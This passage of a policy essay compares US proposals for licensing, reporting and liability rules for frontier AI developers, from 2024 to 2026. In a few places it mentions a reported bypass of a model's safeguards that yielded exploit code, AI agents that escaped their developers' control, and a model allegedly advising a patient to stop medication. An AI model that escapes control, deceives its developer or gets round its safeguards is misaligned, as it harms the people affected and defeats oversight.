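4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The law could make it sue for these remedies, with temporary measures or a fast-tracked case if a catastrophe is imminent. It could also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which would leave much of the real power with the evaluators. This is a power to stop models rather than a licence, because the developer may release a model unless someone intervenes.

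Hassabis proposes that developers at first voluntarily give the standards body up to 30 days to review a model before release. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. That requirement would be a licence, granted on the basis of a private body's tests. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the protocol was ready, or how a developer could appeal.

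Unlike these two designs, OpenAI's proposal from the same period would not let the evaluator block deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

The table compares the Anthropic and Hassabis designs with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's standards body | The White House order |
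|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, plus the developer's revenue or research spending | Benchmark scores | A classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Evidence | The developer's tests and reports, and an independent evaluation | The body's tests, designed with developers at first | Government access to the model |
| Who can block | An agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody at first; later, the body | Nobody, under the order itself |
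| Standard | Four listed violations | A pass on the testing protocol | None published |
| Time for review | No waiting period before release | Up to 30 days in the voluntary phase | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Appeal | Fast-track review by a court | None described | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Withdrawal | Limits on deployed models in extreme cases | None described, though developers would help fix flaws | None |

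### The case for approval in advance

The main argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be put right afterwards. A developer can compensate the victims of a fraud, but not millions of victims of an engineered disease. Amodei gives this reason for making the release of a frontier model depend on testing, and he expects biological risks to follow soon after the cyber risks that Mythos revealed.

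This is a good argument for prevention, but licensing is only one way to prevent harm. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball suggests that private organizations could inspect the largest developers and check their claims about safeguards, while government agencies test models for national-security risks. That could prevent many of the same disasters if developers acted on the findings. Licensing has a clear advantage only when a developer knows its model is dangerous but wants to release it anyway, or doesn't want to find out whether it is.

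Supporters also appeal to precedent. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. However, American regulators approve new aircraft designs and medicines in advance, but let carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government tests cars, publishes the results and can order recalls. Someone who accepts the comparison with cars might therefore favour published standards and a power of recall over licensing.

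The medicines comparison also has a drawback, which Amodei describes elsewhere in the same essay. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he fears that AI will produce more of them than regulators can handle. He would presumably answer that his plan for models covers only four severe risks, while drug regulators examine every drug for every kind of harm. That distinction is fair, but it holds only if the model regulator's remit stays narrow.

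### Objections and replies

#### There is no agreed safety standard

Aircraft inspectors can check a design against detailed requirements, but there is no comparable agreement about which tests a frontier model must pass or how reliable its safeguards must be. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that developers can work this out only through real-world experience with large numbers of users. He warns that a safety standard written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September.

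Hassabis addresses this by making the tests voluntary until they are shown to work and then updating them, perhaps every quarter. Staged release could also supply some of the experience that Ball wants, although a few hundred selected users will find fewer problems than millions of ordinary ones. Neither approach helps much with rare catastrophes, because a test can't be validated against events that haven't happened. Regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and people who agree on the test results could still disagree about that.

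A regulator also needs staff who can do the testing. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

#### Licensing would keep out smaller competitors

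OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

Both of the main designs try to spare small companies, but in different ways. Anthropic's financial thresholds exempt any company with modest revenue and research spending, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger company's. Hassabis's rule exempts models below the frontier but would cover any model that reached the benchmark scores, regardless of who made it or whether its weights were open. His rule is better for safety but worse for competition than Anthropic's. I expect the difference to matter more as training becomes cheaper, because more small companies will be able to build models that only Hassabis's rule would cover.

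#### The largest companies could shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to favour the interests of the companies they regulate. The risk is obvious here because the heads of the leading companies wrote the leading proposals. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" and lets governments appear to be acting.

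Hassabis would fund his standards body mostly from industry, since it needs expensive staff and computers, and would put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Anthropic worries that developers will choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. These measures would reduce the companies' influence over individual decisions more than their influence over the tests, which Hassabis's body would at first develop in consultation with the companies.

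#### The remit would be too broad

Ball doubts that a single body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could deal with every risk from a technology with so many uses. This is a strong objection to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which covered everything from GPT-4 to facial recognition. It is weaker against Anthropic's plan, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make those three worse. Even so, Anthropic expects the list to change, and an agency that already has the power to stop releases would be a convenient choice to handle new risks.

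#### Licensing would concentrate political power

An official who can block a model could use that power to favour a friend or punish an opponent. Ball considers licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology. To limit this risk, Anthropic proposes holding equally capable models to the same standards, allowing the agency to act only on listed violations and giving developers a quick hearing in court. Events in 2026 gave Americans some idea of what can happen without these protections.

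### The American experience in 2026

Trump called off an earlier signing of the executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified test and the framework for voluntary review. It also stated that nothing in that section authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

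Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, released only a few days earlier, or to the related Mythos 5. The department used export controls, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

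Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described, only verbally, a way to bypass the model's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the US government had helped test the safeguards before launch.

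Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. TechCentral also reports that Amazon researchers found the method, and that in one case the model produced code for exploiting a flaw. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Without the government's assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

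On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. Fable 5, which had been unavailable for almost three weeks, returned on 1 July.

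Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for the limited release and knew who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

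#### The confidential framework

The White House said on 3 August that the testing framework was complete but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

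There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A published test could show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. These reasons don't apply to procedural rules, such as who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company becomes a "trusted partner" with early access.

The director of the National Security Agency currently decides which models qualify and also helps set the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to separate these two roles. Federally funded research centres with security clearance would check the classified tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

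The administration does not appear to have asked for public comment on the framework. The order includes no comment period, and agencies generally have to seek public comment only on binding rules, so calling the framework voluntary also avoids the duty to consult. In 2024, by contrast, the Commerce Department invited comments on a rule that would only have required companies to report information. The framework, introduced two years later, might affect whether a model could be released.

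People outside the process wrote letters instead. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several senators asked how it worked. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

#### Is this licensing?

Ball, who worked for Trump, calls the current system a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, reaches the same conclusion. They argue that after the Fable 5 suspension, no company could safely treat a government request as optional. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient company.

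The administration rejects the comparison. It says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry" and accuses the Biden administration of a top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would "not be an FDA for AI". Officials can also point out that the order has no penalty for refusing to take part.

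The critics are right about GPT-5.6, at least in practice. OpenAI held back the model at the government's request and released it more widely once officials agreed. It is less certain that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, since it might have done so anyway to keep good relations with the government. The Fable 5 case was closer to a product recall, because Anthropic released the model without needing a licence and officials restricted it afterwards.

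Whether the arrangement lasted is less clear. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its next model, Astra, for review and that the process had been "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or reveal who took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials could have delayed Astra or asked for changes.

Later that month, the White House turned to what Trump called "self-policing" in an accord with six companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord left in place the export-control powers the government had used in June.

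#### What the episode can tell us about a licensing law

Some of the harm in June happened because the government had not published its criteria. Anthropic could not have checked in advance whether Fable 5 met the standard, and it had no written finding to challenge afterwards. It got its model back by negotiating. A company with less money or fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer, and one with better contacts might never have faced the ban.

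Ball predicted on 26 June that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. Instead, the government cleared Fable 5 four days later and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, with no public standard in place. Approval without criteria doesn't have to be slow or strict, but nobody can tell why officials approved one model and held back another, so it is hard to distinguish caution from favouritism.

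Licensing by statute might not fail in the same way, because a statute could require published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process. But a statute alone would not rule out another Fable 5 case. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, officials could still bypass the licensing agency, as TechCentral points out about Hassabis's plan.

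Anthropic's own framework would probably have prevented the suspension. By the company's account, it had tested the model thoroughly and no evaluator had found a catastrophic risk, so none of the four violations would have applied. If the agency could not act on its own assessment, it would have had no grounds to sue. That would have been a good result if Anthropic was right about the flaw. But if the flaw was as serious as officials feared, the agency would have needed an evaluator to confirm it before acting, while hundreds of millions of people could still use the model.

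## What should developers have to report, and who should check it?

An agency can't judge whether to block a model without information that mostly sits with the developer. A reporting law gives officials some of that information without giving them a veto. "Reporting" can mean any of four duties:

- telling a government, usually in private, about training runs, computing clusters and test results
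- publishing a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them
- reporting incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights
- submitting to an audit by an independent body

A private report may be false, and few people will be able to tell. A published framework can be accurate and still weak. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and an audit's usefulness is limited by the standard the auditor applies.

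The US government tried to make private reports compulsory in 2024. Since then, states have passed laws on frameworks, incidents and audits.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) and allowed 30 days for comment. The bureau had already sent AI companies a compulsory one-off survey that January, under President Biden's 2023 order. The rule would have required companies to report regularly.

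Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau therefore had to explain how developers' safety tests related to defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether enough models were available, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

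The bureau kept the compute thresholds in Biden's order for training runs (10^26 operations) and computing clusters (10^20 operations per second), but it changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in a single data centre, so a company could not have escaped the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so companies could not have halved their totals by counting it as one.

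The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that virtually no model then in use had taken 10^26 operations to train. For a company that did qualify, the process had four steps:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company emails the bureau about any covered activities planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
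3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If the bureau wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
4. Once the company has no more covered activities, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters and can then stop.

The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, which deliberately try to misuse a model or make it fail. They also had to cover anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The bureau was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, influence events or replicate itself.

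This list was a minimum. Bullock (2024), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the bureau could have added any questions it liked, backed by civil and criminal penalties. Bullock still considered the rule a modest procedural measure, because companies mainly had to answer emails. The rule did not let the bureau stop a training run or a release.

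### How often, and how much work?

The trade associations accepted reporting in principle but wanted less of it. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also preferred one or two reports a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) would accept only one. Anthropic asked for two, according to Bullock.

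Safety groups thought that even quarterly reports could miss something important. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit, supported the quarterly schedule but wanted companies to report major changes of plan promptly, for example within a business week. Otherwise, a company could start a risky training run just after filing its report. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) similarly proposed giving companies a week to report unexpected dangerous capabilities.

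The Chamber's proposal for annual reports would leave gaps because the rule's planning period is only six months. A company that reported every January would describe its plans up to July. If it then planned a run for August, the bureau might not hear about it until the following January. Two reports a year would cover every month if plans didn't change, and MIRI's prompt reports would cover any changes. Together, these would probably have given the bureau almost as much warning as quarterly reports, with half the routine paperwork.

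The associations also disputed the bureau's estimate that the rule would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described 333 hours as the maximum per company, but it is the minimum, because dividing the same total among five companies gives 1,000 hours each.

The estimate of 83 hours does look low. That is about two weeks' work for one person, and the Chamber says each report would need input from the teams that run the computers, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and handle legal work. But none of the three associations offered its own estimate, and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can presumably afford to hire a few more staff if the reports take longer.

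SIIA worried about the effect on start-ups, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, worried about open-source projects, which may have informal contributors in several countries and no clear owner of the weights. At the proposed threshold, very few start-ups or volunteer projects would have had to report. More could have had to if the bureau had lowered the threshold. MIRI thought this might become necessary because the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months.

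The Center wanted to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance. Its argument about accuracy had merit, but developers can't use a performance test to give six months' notice of a training run.

A more serious concern was whether the bureau could use the data it received. SIIA warned that too much data could make the information less valuable. Chaudhry asked for more data, including raw test results, odd results that developers might otherwise discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers that disclosed any financial ties to the company. He argued that averages can hide rare results. If a model gives useless answers about a pathogen 99 times and a working protocol once, the average looks reassuring. A small office couldn't read the raw data from every test, but it could have taken summaries for most risks and asked for full results on biological weapons.

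### Who would see the reports?

Nobody wanted the reports to be public. The Federal Register notice stated that the reports would be kept confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. The trade associations wanted the rule to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

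They were also unhappy about sending answers by email. SIIA explained that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message doesn't help if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal, like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, and an isolated system to store the answers.

MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. Training methods that would help a rival build a powerful model would get the strongest protection. Officials could share the results of dangerous-capability tests with the government's AI Safety Institute but not with the public. They could handle harmless general information more freely.

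But MIRI also wanted the bureau to collect far more than the rule listed, including each cluster's location and power supply, the names of large customers, shutdown procedures, and details of employees who had recently left. This information would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. The bureau's own security would matter more as it collected more, and the proposed rule included very little about that security.

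According to Bullock, OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to verify that safe and reliable AI remained available. Restricting its use this way would reassure companies, but it could also stop officials from using the reports to decide whether the country needed new rules.

### Did the bureau have the authority?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the administration was using wartime powers to take control of a private industry. The government had mostly used this part of the Defense Production Act for one-off studies, whereas the proposed reports would continue indefinitely.

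Bullock replies that nothing in the act limits the government to one-off studies, and that Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure, energy and homeland security. He seems right about the text, though a court might have hesitated to read it so broadly. No court had to decide, and a challenge would probably have had to come from a company covered by the rule. None of the leading developers that commented objected to compulsory reporting itself.

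The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. This proved to be good advice, because the rule's main purpose was to carry out Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. Bullock had expected the bureau to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course, but the Commerce Department never finalized the rule.

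The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could again try to require reporting without a new law. But a president can also end reporting requirements created under the Act, so developers have little reason to build their procedures around them. The main American reporting duties now come from the states.

### California's working group and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up an expert group. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and finished its work in June. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and pointed out that no law then required a frontier company to have a safety policy, let alone publish one.

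The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", drawing on research, simulations and the history of other industries. It took no position on any particular bill. Its recommendations included whistleblower protections, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

SB 53 turned parts of this advice into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma et al., 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also forbids misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report serious dangers. It relies more on trusting developers than on verification, since it doesn't require an official to approve the framework or an outside auditor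 to check it.

New York's RAISE Act began as a rather different law, but amendments brought it close to California's. The main differences are in how they handle incidents and penalties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
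| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable public authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

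These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers have many times that revenue. Damage to a company's reputation, or the use of a violation as evidence in a lawsuit, may deter it more than the penalty.

Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary of the state laws by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

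### What would an auditor check?

An Illinois-style compliance audit can show whether a company did what its framework promised, but not whether the promises were good enough. For example, if a framework commits the developer to one test for biological risks and the developer runs it with inexperienced testers, an auditor might truthfully report full compliance.

An audit can be made more demanding by having the auditor test the model itself or by having the government set standards for the framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes the second approach and makes binding federal standards the "keystone" of its plan. The government would develop the standards with industry, base them on the best current practice, and update them regularly. This would prevent a company from choosing an easy test for itself,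 but basing the standards on current practice limits how far they can go beyond what the leading companies already do.

SIIA said in its 2024 comment that outside evaluators can provide valuable evidence but aren't usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. That may have been true of evaluators who got brief access to a model and saw little of the company's internal evidence. It is a weaker objection to audits required by law, because the law can give auditors the access they need.

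Auditors may also need checking. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct to it. Another California bill, SB 813, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. A register can exclude auditors who lie about their qualifications, but it doesn't change who pays them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises Anthropic's draft federal bill because developers might pay their own evaluators under it.

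Government auditors would avoid that conflict of interest. In September 2026, senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But the Commerce Department's testing centre cannot afford to hire many specialists at the salaries AI companies offer. For the next few years, it may be more realistic for the government to assign private auditors and for developers to pay them through a common fund.

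### Does reporting give the state better evidence?

The main argument for reporting is that officials should learn about a technology before choosing heavier rules. Bullock adds that they need practice in deciding which information to collect and working out what it means. NTIA's inconclusive report on open weights supports the argument for reporting, since the companies held much of the evidence the agency lacked.

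The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a less encouraging case. A quarterly report would not have helped, because the suspension came within days of the model's release. Reporting promptly, as MIRI and Chaudhry wanted, might have helped, though Anthropic says the government was already familiar with the safeguards because it had helped test them. Information improves decisions only if officials use it, and a reporting law doesn't require them to explain what they did with it.

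California's incident reports should provide the first real evidence of how well compulsory reporting works, but the public can't see much of it yet. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. The debate about AI agents that escaped their developers' control in 2026 therefore depended largely on what companies and investigators chose to publish.

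Some of those incidents may not have been reportable anyway. Under SB 53, a loss of control or a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone would have to qualify some other way, for example by deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a serious gap, because aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and a frontier model that escapes and does little damage is the closest equivalent.

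#### Reports that nobody can verify

A company can hide a dangerous result by leaving it out of a report. The proposed federal rule included penalties for this but few ways to discover it. Chaudhry suggested comparing several sources. Chip makers would report large sales, data centres would report their chips, and developers would report the hardware used for each training run. An official who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest run it could have completed, and can ask questions if the company reports no run near that size.

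That would work for training runs but not for safety tests, because no record of chip sales can show that a company ignored a worrying answer about a virus. Officials need to hear about that from people who were there. Chaudhry wanted a confidential channel for employees, and *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a voluntary one for staff and outsiders. SB 53's whistleblower protections serve the same purpose, but they depend on somebody being willing to risk a career, so they are a poor substitute for routine checks.

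#### Conflicting state laws

Developers complain that different state laws create a confusing patchwork. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a single federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this approach "reverse federalism", because Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, a draft House bill from the same week would have required independent audits and incident reports, and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

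The California and New York laws don't seriously conflict. They use the same thresholds, and a company that reports every incident within 24 hours will meet both deadlines. It must send two forms to two offices and check two definitions, which is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle to development. State laws would seriously conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, or if several states demanded separate audits by different standards. Illinois has taken the first step towards separate state audits.

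A federal law would be simpler and could be stronger, since the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons that states lack. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that pushed for federal pre-emption, but it could not cancel state laws by itself, as Orzechowski and colleagues explain. If Congress blocked those laws before agreeing on federal duties, developers would have to report less than they do now.

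Anthropic said in June 2026 that states should keep their full powers unless there is a strong federal law. Its October draft bill would override some state laws, including California's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent if the bill counts as a strong federal law. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act.

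#### Security details

A detailed report on a company's defences could help a thief, and a detailed test result could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 therefore lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Redacting public reports is a sensible compromise, but the removed passages may be the ones that matter most. A reader can't tell whether a company hid details that would help attackers or an embarrassing failure. An auditor who can read the full version could tell, so audits are most useful for information that companies have good reasons to keep secret.

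### AI that helps to build AI

Most reporting laws cover training runs, public releases and accidents. A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code, design experiments and train its successor. If this speeds up research considerably, officials may have much less time to respond to each new generation of models.

In October 2026 ARI proposed that developers should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the plan would give the federal government a closer look at this use. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

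In its 2024 comment, MIRI asked the Commerce Department to collect details of how companies were using AI to accelerate their own research, and warned that reports might have to become more frequent as that research sped up. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and proposed that the Commerce Department's testing centre measure the trend. So a leading developer and an advocacy group that wants binding rules now agree that the government should know about it.

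Agreeing on what to report may be harder. The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of research speed if the company is short of chips or good ideas. An estimate of how much AI has sped up the work would be more relevant, but it requires guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. A company could also report how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI agents design and run without step-by-step human direction. That figure wouldn't measure the speed-up directly either, but an auditor could check it against the company's computing records.

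## Should developers be liable for the harm their models do?

A developer can file accurate reports, pass its audits and still release a model that hurts people. Liability law decides who pays for that harm. It can also prevent some of it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. People can already sue AI companies under ordinary law, and many have, so legislatures don't have to act first.

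### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus event, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused them an injury the law recognizes. A developer that never tested whether its model could help people make pathogens might well be negligent if its competitors all ran such tests. It would probably not be liable if it had run the best available tests and missed the danger.

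Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. A product can be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous, because it lacked adequate warnings, or because a particular unit was made incorrectly. Manufacturing defects rarely arise with models, since every copy of the weights is the same. For a design defect, many American courts ask the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

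Under full strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful and the product had no defect. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The rule affects whether a developer releases a model at all. If the best tests can't rule out a danger, a developer that is liable only for negligence can run them, release the model and leave the remaining risk to the public. A strictly liable developer bears that risk itself, so it has a reason to wait or to invent better tests.

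Software companies have mostly escaped strict liability. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), a consumer group's answer to NTIA's questions on open weights, explains that courts have generally let these companies disclaim liability in their licences, which makers of toys and power tools usually can't do. However, a licence binds only the people who accept it, so it would not normally stop a hospital from suing the developer if criminals attacked the hospital with the help of a model it had never used.

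### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant must first prove a defect or a lack of care, which is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication, and they found some of their evidence in OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, those rules treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit but let users override the guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. This is a clever way to show that a safer design was feasible, although a ban on medication advice would also block many useful answers. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI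 says it has since discontinued the model.

Causation can be even harder to prove. If a model gives a terrorist instructions that are also in a textbook, the attack might have happened anyway. This is the question of marginal risk again, but the claimant must answer it for a single event. In three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is similarly arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent does the damage itself, provided the claimant can get the developer's logs.

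The court must also divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer (the business that builds the model into a service) and anyone who misused it. The person who misused the model is often the most to blame but the least able to pay damages. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company blamed his misuse of ChatGPT for at least part of the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. With an open-weight model, several strangers may have modified the weights before the harm occurred.

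Companies also try to divide liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which company ultimately pays, but it usually can't take away the rights of an injured third party.

### Why liability alone may deter too little

Even if every claimant could prove everything, developers might still take too much risk, because nobody can collect more than a company has. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

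expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $20 billion = $20 million

The firm expects to pay for only 2% of the harm it expects to cause. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would save the public $500 million in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the firm only $10 million in expected payments, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

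The largest developers have more to lose. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic might sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much could in theory pay for the whole disaster, but its value depends largely on future profits and would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money.

### Insurance, capital and punitive damages

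One remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance that covers more than their assets are worth. If the insurer can estimate the risk, its premium will roughly equal the payout it expects to make, and it will charge less to a firm that installs the safeguard. The table continues the example.

| Amount available to pay victims | Expected payment | Saving from the $100 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|
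| $20 billion (the firm's assets) | $20 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
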